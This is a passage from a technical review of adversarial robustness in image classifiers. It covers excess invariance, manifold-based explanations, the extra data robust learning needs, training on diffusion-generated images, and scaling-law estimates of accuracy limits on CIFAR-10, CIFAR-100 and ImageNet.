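| ℓ∞ budget | Automatic alterations that changed the class | Alterations by hand that changed the class |
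|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A mathematical proof guaranteed that one network would classify at least 87% of test digits correctly under any alteration up to 0.4. The proof was valid, but it assumed that the original labels stayed correct after the alteration. On the handmade digits, the network agreed with people only 12% of the time. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often, and even some trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network.

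These results also weaken the evidence from class separation. More than a fifth of the altered digits changed class at a budget of 0.3, even though MNIST training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, which should make that budget safe. MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits, so its classes are farther apart than they would be if it included everything people recognise as a digit.

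Excess invariance explains little of the loss in clean accuracy. The robust networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested still classified 99% of clean digits correctly, because the test set contains hardly any digits near the true boundary. They suggest that networks can rely on *overly robust* features, which work in the dataset but not in general. For example, the number of bright pixels is a good clue to an 8 in MNIST but would be a poor one in handwriting generally. The usual budget on CIFAR-10, 8/255, is also well below the 25/255 at which alterations can reliably mislead people, according to earlier work that they cite.

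Excess invariance clarifies the theorems about unavoidable conflict. In the two-coordinate example, coordinate 2 always determines the label, so an attack that turns (1, 0.1) into (1, −0.1) changes the true class. The same is true of the stripes. In the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacked input is usually far more likely to belong to the other class under the true distribution. Stutz and colleagues require the original class to remain the most probable one, so by their definition these inputs are not adversarial examples. They are adversarial examples only if the correct label is the one people would give, since people do not see the weak signals.

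### Which causes depend on a data manifold

One cause is a penalty strong enough to flatten the network along the data manifold as well as off it. The other causes can be stated without referring to a manifold.

| Cause | Does it remain with unlimited data? | Does it need a manifold? |
|---|---|---|
| Useful but fragile signals | Yes, if the budget exceeds the signal | No |
| Classifiers that are too simple | Yes | No |
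| Misleading effect of correct extra data | No | No, but the data must vary unequally |
| Budget covers real changes of class | Yes | No |
| Penalty flattens the network along the manifold | Yes, if the penalty is strong enough | Yes |

The stripes example shows this most clearly because its data fill the whole input space, leaving no off-manifold directions. Geometric regularisation still helps explain when robustness should not reduce clean accuracy. Removing sensitivity to directions in which the data never vary cannot change any answer on clean data. The linear theory of Raghunathan and colleagues is consistent with this. Adding a perturbation perpendicular to a flat manifold meets one of the theory's conditions for preserving clean accuracy, whereas adding one that mixes on-manifold and off-manifold directions may not.

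Real data vary a little in almost every direction, which makes it hard to tell which directions are off-manifold. In the two-coordinate example, coordinate 2 accounts for only 1% of the variance, so anyone estimating the manifold by its main direction of variation would treat coordinate 2 as off-manifold. Suppressing it would then lower clean accuracy from 100% to 90%. An autoencoder that discards fine detail could remove the same kind of signal from photographs.

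Srinivas and colleagues found three regimes, in which accuracy dropped sharply only once on-manifold sensitivity began to fall. If flattening along the manifold were the whole cause of the accuracy loss, weak robust training should barely lower clean accuracy. But in the TRADES results, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell with every increase in the penalty, starting from the lowest setting. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different norms and measured different quantities, but one would expect a steady decline if networks lose fragile signals one after another as the penalty grows.

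## How much of the accuracy cost remains with more data and larger models?

On CIFAR-10, training on many more images has removed most of the loss of clean accuracy. About one to four points remain, depending on the standard network used for comparison. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the best robust networks are still at least five points behind standard networks in clean accuracy. Robust accuracy has also risen but remains far below clean accuracy on all three datasets.

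### The current figures

| Dataset and budget | Robust network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of a standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% (WideResNet-28-10) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.86% | 94.78% (WideResNet-28-10) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 80.75% (WideResNet-28-10) |
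| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 84.19% (a Swin Transformer) |

The robust accuracies are AutoAttack results, except that the CIFAR-100 figure includes a slightly stronger attack. The first and third networks lead their RobustBench rankings. According to *VanillaBench*, the newest model on the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 dated from 2024.

The ImageNet figure for MeanSparse may be too high. MeanSparse adds an operation to a network that is already robust. On CIFAR-10 it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the added operation reduced this to 73.10%, below the leading model's score.

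The table also understates the loss of accuracy, because the standard CIFAR networks are much smaller than the robust ones. The best standard results in *VanillaBench* are 99.5% for CIFAR-10, 96.1% for CIFAR-100 and 91.0% for ImageNet. For robust models whose exact architecture has a published standard result, the average drop in accuracy under ℓ∞ budgets is 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. Including approximate architecture matches raises the CIFAR-100 figure to 17.5 points, but this is probably inflated, because the comparison for the most robust CIFAR-100 network implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%, which is the substitute architecture's accuracy on CIFAR-10.

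Some systems avoid much of the loss of accuracy by combining a robust classifier with a standard one. MixedNUTS, one such system, has a clean accuracy of 83.08% and a robust accuracy of 41.80% on CIFAR-100 on RobustBench. Its clean accuracy is almost eight points higher than the leader's, and its robust accuracy is less than one point lower. It used additional real images, so the comparison is not entirely fair, but the result suggests that much of the loss in a single network is avoidable.

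### Why robust learning can need more data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

x = yθ + σz

Here θ is an unknown vector of length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and z is Gaussian noise with variance 1 in each of the d directions. The noise level σ can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4).

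A single training example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are very noisy, but the noise mostly cancels when the classifier adds up thousands of coordinates.

Under an ℓ∞ attack the noise does not cancel, because the attack lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, take 10,000 dimensions, coordinates of θ equal to ±1, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25:

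- **One training example.** The margin on a new input averages 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost never wrong on clean inputs. The average absolute weight is about 4.07, so the attack lowers the margin by about 10,170 and succeeds about half the time.
- **The average of four examples.** The noise in the weights is half as large. The attack now lowers the margin by about 5,380, and the standard deviation falls to about 1,350, so the attack almost never succeeds.

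A number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for 99% robust accuracy when the budget ε is at most 1/4 and above a threshold that shrinks as d grows. Schmidt and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, any learning algorithm produces classifiers that average barely more than 50% robust accuracy. For a fixed budget, the gap in examples needed between robust and ordinary learning therefore grows roughly as √d, which is about 55 for inputs the size of CIFAR-10 images.

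The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is +1 or −1, and a classifier that first rounds each coordinate needs no more data for robustness than for accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suggest this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white.

The theorem explains why robust accuracy is low when data are scarce, but it doesn't directly explain the loss of clean accuracy. In the Gaussian model, the ideal weights θ are both accurate and robust, and averaging more examples improves both kinds of accuracy. The loss on clean images needs another explanation, such as the effect Raghunathan and colleagues described, in which extra data can be misleading even when correctly labelled.

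### Training on generated images

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, obtained more training images from a diffusion model. They used a model trained only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 training images, generated up to 50 million new ones, and mixed them with the originals during adversarial training. The results below are for WideResNet-70-16 networks with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255:

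| Training images | CIFAR-10: clean | Robust | CIFAR-100: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | 85.29% | 57.14% | 60.86% | 30.03% |
| Original and additional real images | 91.10% | 65.87% | 69.15% | 36.88% |
| Original and 50 million generated images | 93.25% | 70.69% | 75.22% | 42.67% |

The first two rows come from the same 2020 method by Gowal and colleagues, so the difference between them is mostly due to the additional images. The third row also reflects changes in the training procedure.

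Adding 20 million generated images and training longer recovered about three quarters of the clean accuracy that the smaller WideResNet-28-10 lost to adversarial training. Its accuracy rose from 84.55% to 92.44%, which is 2.3 points below the 94.78% of the standard network on RobustBench. *VanillaBench* gives a standard accuracy of 96.0% for the same architecture, which would make the remaining loss 3.6 points.

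Wang and colleagues also varied the number and the quality of the images separately. They measured quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better, and changed it by running the diffusion model for more or fewer steps. All the WideResNet-28-10 networks below trained for the same number of steps:

| Generated images | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
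| None | – | 84.55% | 54.37% |
| 100,000 | 1.82 | 88.20% | 58.85% |
| 500,000 | 1.82 | 90.76% | 62.76% |
| 1 million | 1.82 | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 50 million | 1.82 | 91.24% | 64.53% |
| 1 million | 2.48 | 90.96% | 62.81% |
| 1 million | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% |

Robust accuracy depends on both the number and the quality of the extra images. Adding a million poor images raised robust accuracy less than adding 100,000 good ones. Gains beyond 500,000 images were small, partly because training was too short to make use of them. With 20 million images, training for six times as long raised robust accuracy from 63.7% to 67.3%.

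The extra images also prevented robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls while it keeps rising on training images. Robust test accuracy peaked about a quarter of the way through training and then dropped by nine points when no generated images were used, but it did not drop when 500,000 were added.

A trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remained. With a million generated images, raising the weight of the robustness term in TRADES from 2 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 1.0. Raising it further lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness.

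### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained more than 200 combinations of networks and generated datasets to predict how far this approach could go. One of their formulas for the loss on CIFAR-10 is

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89 · (1 + FID)^(−0.28)/D^0.23 + 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

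where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but slowly: halving the second term takes about 20 times as many images. The third term depends only on image quality, so it sets a limit that no amount of data or computing power can remove.

Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a straight line that converts this loss to robust accuracy under PGD. Together, the two formulas imply these limits for an infinitely large network and dataset:

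- about 76% at an FID of 6.79
- about 84% at an FID of 1.65, the best of their generators
- about 90% at an FID of 0, which would mean unlimited perfect images

These limits are extrapolated well beyond the measured accuracies. An alternative formula, which fits the lowest-quality data better, gives about 87% for the last limit.

The formulas suggested that the best network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation on more images, had a robust accuracy of 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and almost the same clean accuracy. The current CIFAR-10 leader came from the same study and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train. Reaching the estimated human level would take about 10³⁰. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* also derives scaling laws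 and notes that the best models already depend on very large computing budgets at industrial laboratories.

The human accuracy figure comes from a small study in which three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that fooled the leading network. They got about 64% right on average. If they had classified all the other attacked images correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

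This agreement is weak evidence that the ceiling is real. The participants scored about 25 points higher on the unaltered versions of the same images but still got about one in nine wrong, so roughly a third of their errors on the attacked images would probably have occurred without an attack. The attacks also targeted the network rather than the participants.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change what people see in an image, at least when the attack targets a very robust network. They judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%. The weaker attack used in training can have the same effect, and it altered one picture of a horse so that it could pass for a dog. Training on such images with their original labels could cause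 the excess invariance that Tramèr and colleagues described, so the budget itself may cause part of the remaining loss of accuracy.

### What the gains imply for the geometric account

Generated images sample the estimated data manifold more densely, so the geometric account predicts that they will help. But the Gaussian model, which has equal noise in every direction and no manifold, also predicts a benefit from more data.

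Adding 500,000 generated images to the original 50,000 raised robust accuracy by more than eight points. Denser coverage alone is unlikely to explain this gain, because on a 20-dimensional manifold the extra images reduce the typical spacing between neighbours by only about 11%. The network is probably learning patterns that hold in the gaps between the training images.

A simple shortage of real data doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 results either. The diffusion model learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so its images contain no new information. The lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues applies to every learning algorithm, including one that first trains an image generator, so if CIFAR-10 had too few photographs by that bound, generated images could not have helped. The photographs evidently contained enough information for about 70% robust accuracy, but adversarial training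 on them alone didn't reach it. The diffusion model may have helped by capturing the shape of the data distribution, which would fit a broad version of the geometric account, or just by preventing the classifier from memorising its training set.

More real photographs do help when they are available. On TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, Wang and colleagues generated a million images with each of two diffusion models:

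| Source of the generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.56% | 21.56% |
| Model trained on TinyImageNet | 53.62% | 23.40% |
| Model trained on all of ImageNet | 65.19% | 31.30% |

The last two rows used the same number of generated images, so most of the difference probably comes from the additional photographs used to train the second model. Some of it could be due to leakage, because TinyImageNet is a subset of ImageNet and the second model may have learned from the test images.

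The experiments on image quality do not distinguish between the two explanations. Poor images may lie off the manifold, but they are also samples from the wrong distribution, which would hurt any learning method. FID measures the whole distribution, not just the distance from the manifold. Labels also affect accuracy. When Wang and colleagues generated images without specifying a class and labelled them afterwards, the FID was 1.96, close to the 1.88 of one of their class-specific sets, but clean accuracy was 1.3 points lower and robust accuracy 0.6 points lower.

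In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) trained classifiers on diffusion-generated images and added a penalty that pulls the classifier's internal features for an attacked image towards a diffusion model's features for the original. Adding the penalty improved both clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 the features came from the same diffusion model as the images, so that model contributed something beyond additional samples.

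Huang and colleagues also found that generated images led classifiers to represent the data in fewer dimensions, but the feature penalty did not necessarily have this effect. The result for generated images concerns the network's internal features, not its sensitivity to changes in the image, so it does not by itself show a closer fit to a low-dimensional manifold. In the input space, Salvatore and colleagues found that even the most robust networks accept sets of images with far more dimensions than the set of real photographs.

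A more direct test would measure how much of the input gradient lies along the manifold in networks trained with different numbers of generated images. If the geometric account explains the gains, this share should rise along with robust accuracy. If only robust accuracy rises, the extra images must be helping in some other way.
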